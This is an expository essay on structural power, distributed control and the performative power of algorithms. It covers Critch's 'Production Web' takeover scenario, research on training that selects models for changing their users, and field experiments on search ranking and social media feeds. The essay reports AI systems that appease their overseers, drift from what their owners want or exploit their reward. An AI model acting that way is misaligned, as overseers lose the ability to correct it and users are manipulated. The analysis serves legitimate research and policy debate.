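Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, used "structural power" for something that agents do have. Her *States and Markets* (1988), quoted in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, defines it as the power to shape the structures of the world economy within which other states, companies and scientists have to operate. It confers "the power to decide how things shall be done". She named four sources of this power: control over security, over production, over credit, and over knowledge, beliefs and ideas. Abizadeh calls it "structuring power".

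Her standard example was the United States. A chapter in *Susan Strange and the Future of Global Political Economy* (2016), edited by Randall Germain, finds that the 2008 financial crisis confirmed her view. It points out that the United States acted as lender of last resort to other countries, and that the dollar did not collapse even at the height of the crisis. The lending is better evidence of structuring power because it was something the United States did. The dollar held up because a great many investors kept holding it for their own reasons, which looks more like an advantage of position.

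Strange's sense of structural power matters for markets because authorities decide how large a role markets have and which rules they operate under, as described in the same chapter of her book (published in Spanish as *El poder en la economía mundial*, 2025). A government that cannot raise the price of its own bonds may still be able to decide who can trade them.

Tumin and Edelmann (2025) extend her idea to AI in the discussion paper *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*. They argue that systems which forecast events and act on the forecasts shape people's options before anyone makes a visible decision. They offer no measurements, but they give a useful list of people to look for, including whoever framed the objective a system optimises, whoever set its thresholds, and whoever designed the means of overriding it. These people all have structuring power, even though Tumin and Edelmann say that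 the systems themselves exercise the influence from day to day.

### The power that comes from a position

"Structural power" often means the power an agent has because of its place in a structure. *Structure, psychology, power* (2008) gives the example of a television news producer or newspaper publisher, who can change what the public thinks and does by changing how stories are told. According to the essay, a person's position determines their capacity for power but not whether they exercise it.

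Abizadeh finds this broad sense nearly useless, since almost all social power depends on position. Even your power to lift a boulder depends partly on property rules, because they are part of why other people don't stop you. He therefore reserves "structural power" for elicitory power, which needs no action, when it comes from a position. The news producer has to edit something, so her power over the public is structural only in the broad sense. But in a patriarchal society, others may defer to what a man seems to want before he has said or done anything. His power is structural in the strict sense, and it passes Abizadeh's welcome test.

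Strict structural power need not be a privilege. Abizadeh notes that some forms of it may be equal or reciprocal, for example if everyone in a village deferred a little to everyone else's wishes.

A large search company could have all of these powers. It has structuring power because it sets the terms on which websites compete for readers, and it has positional power in the broad sense whenever it uses its front page to promote something. It has strict structural power if website owners guess what it wants and provide it without being asked. The network of links, habits and advertising contracts around the company has structure power, which would probably outlast the company. If a regulator broke the company up, it would lose much of its positional power, but websites might go on competing for clicks much as before.

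### Harms to individuals and harms at scale

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar use "structural" to describe a way of criticising a practice, which need not involve any claim about who has power. They distinguish it from interactional criticism, which concerns how agents treat one another and is made on behalf of the individuals who are wronged. These individuals have what Benn and Lazar call self-authenticating claims, facts about a person that are enough on their own to give others a moral duty. The case against slavery rested on such claims and did not depend on how many people accepted it.

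Structural criticism is about the social pattern that the interactions add up to, including the distribution of power, knowledge and resources, and cumulative effects that hardly matter to any one person but matter greatly in total. Suppose a feed makes each of 100 million users lose one minute of sleep a night. Together they lose about 1.7 million hours, or 190 years, of sleep every night. Benn and Lazar think that nobody has an individual claim to a particular total or distribution, so a society has to decide together which ones it wants. This makes it harder for structural critics to win, because persuading other people is part of what makes their cause right.

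Benn and Lazar's discussion of privacy shows why they think the extra work is necessary. Suppose a company trains a model on data from people who have shared both their browsing habits and a sensitive fact, such as their sexuality. The model can then estimate that fact for people who have shared only their habits. A sample of about a fifth of the population may be enough. Once that many people have agreed to share everything, the others gain little by holding back, because the company can make nearly the same inferences about them anyway. Each person who consented did so freely and, in Benn and Lazar's view, probably wronged nobody. An objection that considers one user at a time will therefore miss how the combined consent of many users makes everyone else's choice almost worthless.

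Benn and Lazar criticise what they call automated influence, the use of AI to analyse people's data and deliver targeted interventions "intended to shape their behaviour". Advertising, search and recommendation feeds all qualify, since their operators want people to click, buy or keep watching. Unintended influence falls partly outside this definition. A video feed is automated influence because its designers aim to shape how long people watch, and a structural critic can count lost sleep among its cumulative effects even though nobody intended it. A bond market falls entirely outside the definition. So would a chatbot that gives everyone slightly worse advice, if its developer was only trying to answer questions and did not target anyone. The structural method would still work for both, because cumulative effects can be just as large when nobody intended to shape behaviour.

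### What "distributed control" could mean

"Distributed control" has no settled definition in this debate. Engineers use it for a system in which many local controllers each measure and adjust their own part of a process, and no central controller manages all of it. A factory may use one controller for each tank and another for each pump, so one failed controller does not stop the plant. But an engineer designed the system, chose its targets and can change them, so only its operation is distributed.

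Social systems often lack such a designer. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) try to define control broadly enough to include these systems. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, as long as the result is not a foregone conclusion. Humanity does not control the sunrise, for example, because the sun rises whether or not people want it to. The authors call whatever sets the goals an entity and whatever achieves them a system, and one thing can be both.

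The system needs a control loop for sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The next measurement reflects the effect of the heating. The loop must also have enough capacity to do its job. It will fail if the heater cannot cope with a blizzard or the thermostat measures the temperature only once a year. Following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Chin and colleagues call this necessary capacity requisite variety. They also require the goals of any subsystems to fit those of the whole. A delivery company can control its deliveries without steering its lorries if bonuses and schedules give the drivers reason to arrive on time.

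None of this requires a designer or a central decision-maker. Chin and colleagues' example is the field of mathematics. Nobody set up the field as a whole, and it has no formal list of members, but it reliably produces new mathematics. They infer its goal from what mathematicians do. This makes the definition flexible, perhaps too flexible. If an observer can infer a goal from whatever a group regularly produces, the observer could say that the housing market aims at segregation. A safer test is whether the group returns to its course after something disturbs it. If it does, that is evidence of a loop, and the observer does not have to guess at a goal.

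Chin and colleagues also discuss theorists who argue that no one controls politics or public debate because outsiders can only disturb such systems, not command them. These theorists propose instead to observe a system and shape the conditions in which it operates. Chin and colleagues reply that this is close to what they themselves mean by control, and it is what the delivery company does with its drivers.

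### Processes that outlast their agents

The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed the term "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP) for a pattern that persists whoever takes part in it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Critch observes that talking the whole group out of the restaurant can be easier than talking one person out of it.

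Critch thinks that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it going, and his main example is competitive pressure. Customers and investors notice which companies produce more cheaply and move their money to those companies, and the others shrink. This loop has all three of Chin and colleagues' functions, although nobody runs it. Critch warns against treating such processes as agents. He also does not think they are all bad, and a competition between private regulators to find better ways of making AI safe might be a good one.

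Andrew Critch's Production Web story shows how competition between automated companies could end in human extinction. Software companies sell an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and utilities. Within a few years they have replaced almost all of their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and courts that judge companies by the prices consumers pay can find no harm. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend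 on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines do not need, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changes who does what, but the story ends the same way each time. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate instead of being left behind, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones give way. Critch concludes that making each AI system safe would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

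Several AI researchers objected in the comments that the story depends on the failure it claims not to need. If each company's AI really served its owners, it would warn them about what was coming and spend some of the profits on keeping them alive. A company can invest as much as its rivals and still pay out the proceeds when its shareholders ask. One commenter estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99% would lose about half of their share of the economy by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is nearer a third. Either way, looking after people would cost a company very little for a very long time. Another commenter added that the governments of a few large countries could force a halt if their own AI advisers told them they were about to die.

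Critch answered that a board might tell its AI to stop checking in because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but none could risk stopping first. He also argued that serving one's owners is a matter of degree, and compared it with the difference between 1 and 0.9999. Multiplying 1 by itself always gives 1, but multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. His critics replied that an AI that pleases its board day to day while drifting away from what the board wants is what people mean by a misaligned system.

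The critics have the stronger argument about the story itself. Critch's comparison assumes that small errors compound and nobody corrects them, but whether owners could keep correcting them is what the two sides dispute. His three versions also end alike because he wrote them that way, so they illustrate robustness without being evidence of it. One reviewer who admired the post noted that large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and that customers sometimes rebel. But these objections concern the strength of the competitive loop. They don't undermine the concept of an agent-agnostic process, and they suggest studying one by measuring how quickly companies that resist the pressure lose business.

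### Three tests for distributed control

Critch's walkers suggest testing for distributed control by removing any single part and seeing whether the pattern survives. A second test is to push the system away from its usual state and see whether it returns. If it doesn't, there is no control loop. A system that passes both tests has distributed control. Looking for an agent who could choose a different state for it to return to then shows how steerable the system is.

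Suppose a building has 200 rooms, each with its own electric heater and a thermostat set to 20°C. If one heater breaks and its room falls to 10°C, the building's average temperature falls by only 0.05°C, and the heaters next door replace some of the heat lost through the walls. If someone opens a window, the heater in that room comes on. The network therefore passes the first two tests, within the limits of its heaters. It is also highly steerable, because the building's manager can set every thermostat to 17°C. On Chin and colleagues' account, the manager is in control and the thermostats are only the system, because the thermostats set no goals of their own.

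Nearly any system fails the removal test if the test covers everything the system depends on. A power cut, for example, would turn off every heater. The test should therefore cover only the parts that sense, decide and intervene.

A price system is harder to judge. Suppose that at a price of p pounds a sack, buyers want 120 − 10p thousand sacks of flour a week and sellers offer 20 + 10p thousand. At £5 both amounts are 70. If the price is £6, buyers want 60 and sellers offer 80, so 20 thousand sacks go unsold and sellers cut their prices. Let them adjust the price each week in proportion to the gap:

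new price = p + k × (demand − supply)

Here k measures how strongly sellers react. Each week the distance from £5 is multiplied by 1 − 20k. If k is 0.03, the price goes from £6 to £5.40 and then to £5.16, moving back towards £5. If k is 0.12, the price goes from £6 to £3.60 and then to £6.96, and each correction overshoots by more than the last. The same loop can therefore stabilise or destabilise a market, depending on how strongly people react. A bond market can become unstable in this way when falling prices force investors who have borrowed money to sell even more.

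When the flour market corrects itself, it closes the gap between supply and demand rather than restoring a price of £5. If buyers came to want 20 thousand more sacks at every price, the price would settle at £6, and nothing would pull it back. Removing one small buyer or seller would change almost nothing, unlike removing a company that mills half the flour. No ordinary trader can redirect the market, but a government can by taxing flour, rationing it or buying it up, which is structuring power in Strange's sense. A competitive market in ordinary conditions therefore has distributed control over shortages and gluts and is moderately steerable, but only from outside.

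Suppose a company retrains its video feed every night on that day's clicks. Removing any one user or video would change the feed little. But the feed cannot work without the retraining process, which determines what every user sees, so it fails the first test. The company can also redirect the feed easily by training it on something other than clicks. Many people contribute to what the feed does, but its control is not distributed the way a market's is.

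The correction test can give different results for different effects of the same feed. If users tire of cooking videos, clicks fall and the next night's training moves the feed towards something else, so the feed controls its click rate. It might also control how much sleep users lose. If they started to put their phones away at eleven, late-night clicks would drop, and retraining would favour whatever still kept people up. The feed would then be correcting their earlier bedtimes, even if it had no data about sleep. But if the feed also makes people slightly more pessimistic, and pessimists and optimists click equally often, it doesn't control their mood. If good news cheered everyone up, nothing in the training would correct for the change, so the feed would have influenced their mood without controlling it.

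A feedback loop can also carry a system further from where it was, which is the opposite of control. If the feed shows a video more often because people clicked on it, more people will click on it, and a small early lead may become a large one.

Influence without corrective feedback is not control, though it may still be power, as the search company's influence over the clinic's readers was. If a newspaper had praised the clinic after its fall to ninth place and its readers had returned, nothing in the search engine would have driven them away again. The distinction affects what a remedy can achieve. If a feed has made people gloomy without controlling their mood, something else can cheer them up and the improvement may last. But if the feed controls how late they stay up, deleting the video that kept them awake will do little good, because after the next night's training the feed will show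 them another video that has the same effect.

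## Formal models of influence over a population

A regulator who suspects that a video feed makes people sleep less might ask how much the company could change their sleep by changing the feed. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) offers a measure for this kind of question. It defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in a population that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. The paper proposes the measure mainly for competition law, where regulators usually judge a firm's market power by its market share or by how far it can raise prices above its costs. Neither works well when a service is free and people can open accounts they never use.

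### How performative power works

The definition is:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over every u in U

U is the population, |U| is the number of people in it, and u is one of them. z(u) is that person's current data, such as the minutes they sleep. F is the set of actions the firm could take, usually the algorithms it could deploy at a given moment, and f is one of them. z_f(u) is what the person's data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is the distance between z(u) and z_f(u). E averages over chance, since a person's sleep varies from night to night. Summing over U and dividing by |U| gives the average for the whole population. The supremum, sup, is the largest such average that the firm's actions can reach or approach.

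Suppose a feed has three users, who sleep 400, 420 and 440 minutes a night. If the company promoted gripping videos at bedtime, they would sleep 390, 400 and 440 minutes. The distances are 10, 20 and 0, which average 10. If it promoted dull videos instead, they would sleep 430, 420 and 470 minutes, and the average distance would be 20. If these are the only two actions available, P is the larger average, 20 minutes, which comes from the action that would benefit users.

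The investigator has to choose the population, the data, the distance and the actions, and the result depends on these choices. The same company might have little power over viewers' sleep but a great deal over how long creators' videos are. The investigator doesn't need to know what the company wants or where its market ends. Measuring the effect of any one available action gives a lower bound on P, and Hardt and colleagues use existing research on the position of search advertisements in this way.

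A firm that profits from accurate predictions can improve them in two ways. It can learn more about people as they are, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video company could find out which viewers like serials, or it could get more viewers hooked on them. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering:

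loss from learning ≤ loss from the best steering + 4 × L × P

The loss is the average prediction error after the firm deploys its model, and L is the most that the error can change when a person's data move by one unit. No action moves people more than P on average from where they are now, so any two actions lead to populations at most 2P apart. Testing a model on one of these populations rather than the other therefore changes its loss by at most 2LP. The proof uses this bound twice, once for the model chosen by learning and once for the model chosen by steering, so steering can reduce the loss by at most 4LP. If L is 1 and P is 0.05, the limit is 0.2.

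### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues use a model called strategic classification to study what gives a firm performative power. In this model, people change their own features to get a favourable decision. For example, a lender might approve anyone whose score reaches a threshold, and applicants can raise their scores at a cost. If a loan from this lender is worth £500 more to them than the best alternative, they will spend up to £500 to reach the threshold.

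This limits the lender's power. If the regulator measures changes in score by their cost, P cannot exceed £1,000, because an applicant who has already moved £500 in one direction could at most return to the start and move £500 in the other. If the alternative were just as good, the lender would have no power, even as a monopoly.

A single threshold rarely reaches the ceiling, because applicants far above it don't need to do anything and those far below it give up. With a separate threshold for each applicant, the lender could demand as much as each was willing to do, so personalisation increases performative power. In a simple version of the model, a monopoly that only learns from data sets its threshold where applicants are as likely to repay as not. A monopoly that steers raises the threshold by the full value of the surplus, £500 in this example, and leaves some successful applicants no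 better off than they would have been elsewhere.

Competition can reduce this power to zero. Suppose a second lender offers an identical loan, and applicants always go to the lender with the lower threshold. Each lender lowers its threshold to attract the other's customers until going any lower would lose money. If one then raised its threshold, applicants would go to the other instead of changing their scores. In a similar economic model of prices, two firms selling the same product undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

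The result depends on strong assumptions. Both lenders must have settled on the same threshold, applicants must be able to switch freely, and neither lender may accept a loss to influence applicants. These assumptions fit social networks poorly, because people can't easily leave a network that all their friends use.

Even under these assumptions, the lenders influence applicants, many of whom still adapt to reach the shared threshold. Each lender has zero performative power because it cannot change applicants' behavior on its own. Neither lender can raise the threshold or profitably lower it.

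### How retraining changes people

A firm can also change people's behaviour without trying to steer it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When people's behaviour drifts away from a model's predictions, companies usually retrain the model on newer data.

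Suppose that a video company predicts how long people will watch, and promotes its videos more heavily when the prediction is high. Average watch time in minutes is:

watch time = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

The first model predicts 10 minutes, and people watch for 15. The company retrains the model on the new data, so it predicts 15, and people watch for 17.5. The next models predict 17.5, 18.75 and 19.375. The predictions approach 20, and the gap halves each time. A prediction of 20 would be exactly right, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

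The company wanted only accurate predictions at each step, and nobody aimed for 20 minutes, but the predictions now cause half of all watch time. The company would struggle to notice this from the model's accuracy, because the final model is perfectly accurate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of this research, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point give no reason to doubt the model.

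The loop also passes the correction test for control. If a fault reduced the prediction to 12 minutes, people would watch for 16 minutes, and the next three models would predict 16, 18 and 19 minutes. Watch time would return to 20 minutes even though nobody chose it.

If watch time is a + b × prediction, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by b. Retraining therefore converges to a/(1 − b) from any starting point if b is between −1 and 1. If a is 10 minutes and b is 1, each model predicts 10 minutes more than the last, and there is no stable point. If a is 10 minutes and b is −1, predictions that start at 10 alternate between 10 and 0. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a watch-time example of the same form.

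Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general condition for convergence to a unique stable point:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the model's influence, the most the data can move when the model's settings move by one unit. γ describes how sharply the error curves upwards around the best setting, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the data or the settings change. For squared error in the watch-time example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Since ε is 0.5, retraining converges.

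If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a later survey, repeats this warning. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples works like a traffic app that predicts whether a bridge will jam. If the app puts the chance of a jam at half or more, every driver avoids the bridge and it stays clear. If the app gives a lower figure, every driver uses the bridge and it jams. Each retraining therefore reverses the last prediction, and the cycle never ends.

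### Comparing retraining with deliberate steering

A company that steers would usually end up somewhere other than the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same calculation works for clicks. Suppose a feed shows a football clip to equal numbers of football fans and other people. Without the feed's influence, 70% of the fans and 30% of the others would click, but the feed's prediction moves each group's click rate by a quarter of the distance between the prediction and 50%.

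Retraining settles on predictions of 76.7% for fans and 23.3% for everyone else, and both match the actual click rates. A company that minimised its error after deployment would instead predict 90% and 10%, and the actual rates would be 80% and 20%. Each prediction would be off by 10 percentage points, but the average squared error would fall from about 0.179 to 0.170 because people would have become more predictable. This steering moves fans' click rate by 10 points, while retraining moves it by 6.7 points with no attempt to steer, so in this example a ban on deliberate steering would leave two thirds of the effect in place.

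Hardt, who is more optimistic about where retraining leads, shows that a company can make retraining converge under positive feedback of any strength if it penalises large predictions heavily enough. Suppose b is 1.2, so that ordinary retraining would make predictions grow without limit. A suitable penalty halves each new prediction to 5 + 0.6 × the old one, and predictions settle at 12.5 minutes. People then watch for 25 minutes, so the company has stopped the growth by accepting a model that underestimates watch time.

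He also shows that when the feed uses only the order of its predictions, retraining can recover the order of the videos' underlying quality, even if promotion drives 90% of clicks and quality only 10%. But this assumes that all videos respond equally to promotion. Suppose that without promotion people would watch a documentary for 10 minutes and a soap opera for 8, and that b is 0.2 for the documentary and 0.6 for the soap opera. Retraining settles at 12.5 minutes for the documentary and 20 for the soap opera, which reverses their order. The feed ends up favouring the videos that promotion affects most, although nobody designed it to do so.

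A company can measure this influence if it keeps its old predictions. In the original example, the predictions were 10, 15 and 17.5. Dividing the second change by the first gives 2.5/5 = 0.5, which is b, and 15 − 0.5 × 10 gives the 10 minutes that people would have watched anyway. Two rounds of retraining are enough if nothing else changes at the same time. Hardt offers this as a shortcut to the stable point, but it also makes it harder for a company to claim that it could not have known its effect on viewers.

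The same mathematics applies to chatbots that learn partly from text written by earlier chatbots. If 90% of each new training set comes from the previous model and 10% from people, each round removes a tenth of the remaining difference between the model's writing and human writing, so about a tenth of the original difference is left after 22 rounds. But Hardt treats human writing as fixed. If people started to write like the chatbot, the model would be converging on human writing that it had helped to change.

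### When training favours models that change people

In the watch-time example, training doesn't favour a model for increasing watch time, but other training methods can select models because of how they change people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how this might happen by accident. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's incoming data that the system causes. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict.

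Krueger and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour whenever that behaviour would improve its score, and that the incentive is hidden if training would not teach the system to exploit it. A recommender that learns only from the current reader's click gets no credit for making tomorrow's readers more predictable, so its incentive to do so is hidden. An engineer could reveal this incentive by changing the training method, even if the system's official goal stayed the same.

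Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. By defecting, the program gains half a point more in the current round than it would by cooperating, but loses a point in the next. A program rewarded only for the current round should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, because copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, scored well and survived. Q-learning, another training method, also produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs, without this selection.

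The second test was a simulated news service. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers used the service less if the top article did not interest them. Over 20 runs, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Population-based training increased these shifts only among models that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate models changed their readers less than they did under ordinary training.

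This simulation shows that a training method can increase a system's influence while the goal stays the same. A company that ran many versions of a feed for a month and kept the ones with the best figures would be making a similar selection by hand, even if none of its engineers knew why those versions did better. The simulation is not evidence that real news feeds change their readers, because Krueger and colleagues built the influence into it.

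They tried rotating programs through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of changing one copy went to the next program to arrive. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A revised version of the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cites 2024 research by Pan and colleagues that raises a similar concern about generative models. In that research, feedback loops encouraged the models to exploit their reward in harmful ways that accuracy tests did not detect.

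### Many firms using one algorithm

Influence can also build up when organisations independently choose the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, find that overall decisions can get worse when everyone uses the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces and no fault or shock occurs. People also often worry that one fault will affect every organisation, as one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop, or that an applicant whom the software rejects will be unable to find work anywhere.

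In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithmic ranking from a single vendor. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use human evaluators, the second firm gets a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, but if both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name from the same list, which may contain mistakes.

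A small example shows how this can trap both firms. Three candidates are worth £30,000, £20,000 and £10,000 to either firm. Humans put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The calculation uses the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for humans and 0.46 for the algorithm. A firm's average gain is:

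| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | £22,415 | £22,288 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | £22,766 | £22,358 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up £57 worse off than if both had kept their human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some level of algorithmic accuracy always produces this result if two conditions hold: an independent second opinion helps the firm that chooses second, and that firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The problem disappears when the algorithm is accurate enough, because a nearly perfect ranking contains few mistakes for the firms to share.

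The loss in this example is only about a quarter of 1%, and the theorem shows that a loss is possible, not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture. Influence can still be highly concentrated when the loss of welfare is small. Once both firms use the vendor's ranking, a change to it can affect every hire in the market.

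### Ten apps and one supplier

Performative power can represent this kind of concentration, provided that the investigator looks at the right company. Suppose that ten apps each serve a tenth of a population, and that all of them run on the same model. An app can change its own settings, and the supplier can update the model. Either change shifts each user it reaches by at most 0.05 on some scale of opinion:

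each app: 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.005

the supplier: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05

A regulator who studied only the apps would find ten weak competitors and miss a supplier with ten times the power of any of them. The result also depends on the population. If the regulator counted only one app's users, that app's power would be 0.05 as well.

Hardt and colleagues find the same pattern in a market where each person is equally likely to use any of several identical firms. With ten firms, each has a tenth of a monopoly's power, and if they collude, together they have all of it. The ten apps don't need to collude, because a single update from their supplier changes all of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note in their survey that a new traffic service would reduce an existing one's effect on traffic. But if both services bought their predictions from the same supplier, the new one would do little to reduce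 the supplier's effect.

When firms have no common supplier, each firm's power can shrink almost to nothing while their combined influence remains. Hardt and colleagues show that as the number of identical firms grows, the market approaches the stable point that a single firm would reach by retraining. In the watch-time example, a thousand small feeds would still leave people watching for 20 minutes, although each feed could change the average by only a thousandth as much as a monopoly. Firms that retrain on the same population can also settle into a joint stable state under conditions like those for a single firm, according to *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026).

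A bond market is harder to fit into the definition, which requires a firm with a set of available actions. Each small investor has almost no performative power over a government's budget, and no one can choose for all of them to sell at once. An investigator could calculate the performative power of a central bank, or of a regulator that can suspend trading, but it is undefined for the market itself. The measure therefore combines effective power with steerability, and it does not apply to influence that nobody can redirect.

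Distances are never negative, so movements in opposite directions do not cancel. If a feed moves half of its users 0.05 to the left and the other half 0.05 to the right, average opinion does not change, but the average distance is 0.05. The average distance is therefore useful for detecting polarisation. It is difficult to measure in practice, because nobody can observe the same person with and without a change at the same moment. An experimenter who compared the average opinion of two groups would find no difference in this example, and would have to look at how spread out the opinions were.

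Because P ignores direction, it also cannot show whether a company would move everyone the same way or push them apart. It doesn't show how the change is distributed either, since shifting five people in a hundred by a whole unit gives the same 0.05 as shifting everyone by 0.05. Dahl saw no valid way to add up power over different people. Performative power does add it up, but only after the investigator has decided how much each kind of change counts.

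The definition also covers actions at one point in time and leaves out how long their effects last. An opinion that shifts for an afternoon counts as much as one that shifts for a decade, unless the investigator includes duration in the data. In the ten-app example, the supplier's power would matter much less if the apps could switch to another model the next morning.

Hardt and colleagues explicitly separate power from harm, and describe performative power as a sign of potential harm that deserves investigation. A feed that could give everyone an extra hour of sleep has the same performative power as one that could take an hour away.

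The formula also leaves out intention. If two companies have the same users and the same options, they have the same P, even if one planned to reach 20 minutes of watch time and the other reached it through routine retraining. On Russell's definition, only the company with the plan exercised power in producing those 20 minutes. Abizadeh would need to know whether the other company would want to change its feed once it understood what the feed was doing.

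## Controlled experiments on search, feeds and writing assistants

To estimate a system's performative power, researchers usually assign people at random to different versions of it and compare the results. In most of these experiments, the researchers designed the alternative version themselves. The results therefore show how much a system could influence people, but a company's ordinary product may influence them less or in another direction.

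### Rearranging search results

Researchers who cannot change Google's ranking can still change how its results appear on a volunteer's screen. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this with a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers used between September 2023 and January 2024 while searching as they normally would. Whenever one of them searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random and revealed the results. The volunteers knew about the study, but nothing they said in a trial round suggested they noticed the changes.

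On Google, the extension could swap any two of the first three ordinary results. It could also hide the shopping box, either alone or with the advertisements at the top, or hide both and swap the first two results. When the page was unchanged, people clicked the first result in 43% of cases. When that result appeared second, they clicked it in 24% of cases, a 44% drop. When it appeared third, its click rate fell by 27 percentage points from the original 43%. Clicks on the second result fell by 39% when it was moved to third.

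Whichever result was placed first got the most clicks. Clicks alone would therefore support almost any order a search engine had chosen for the top three, as happens at the stable point of a retrained model. Google's own order did contain some information, because its first choice got more clicks in first place than the other two results did when placed there.

The experiment imitates, in a mild form, conduct for which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival price comparison services down its results, often by several places, and had put its own service in a prominent box. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated the effect of similar changes on searches where the box would normally appear:

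| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Adding the box | 23% |
| Adding the box and advertisements | 44% |
| Adding the box and moving the result down one place | 53% |
| Adding the box and advertisements, and moving the result down one place | 66% |

They then worked through the case of a rival service that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those while it ranks first or second. They assumed that the loss in second place would be a fifth smaller than the 66% in first place, and cautiously applied the smaller figure to both:

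0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

On these assumptions, Google could redirect about 30% of the rival's visitors.

These percentages are less certain than they look. The paper shows its confidence intervals only on charts, and the roughly 45,600 clicks left after cleaning came from 85 people the researchers had recruited personally. The shopping box appeared in only 3.2% of cases, so the whole table is based on fewer than 2,000 clicks. The estimates for swapped results are more reliable, partly because the Commission had reported a similar loss in the United Kingdom when a result fell two places. The Bing sample contained only about 600 searches, and the researchers advise caution about it.

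They also measured each effect over only one search and assumed that rearranging one page would not change how someone used the next. If a search engine ranked its results worse for a year, people might learn to scroll further or go elsewhere. An experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results.

### Switching feeds off at Facebook and Instagram

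People can click on a different link without changing their minds, so researchers who study opinions usually have to survey people. Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to run three feed experiments around the US presidential election, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. One of their main outcomes was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one.

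*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. For a random group, the platform lowered the ranking of every post from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Such posts fell to 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about enough to move someone from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

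In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations. In the third experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. According to the science news service Scimex, this cut political news in the feed by more than half and made people less well informed about the news, but again had no significant effect on polarisation.
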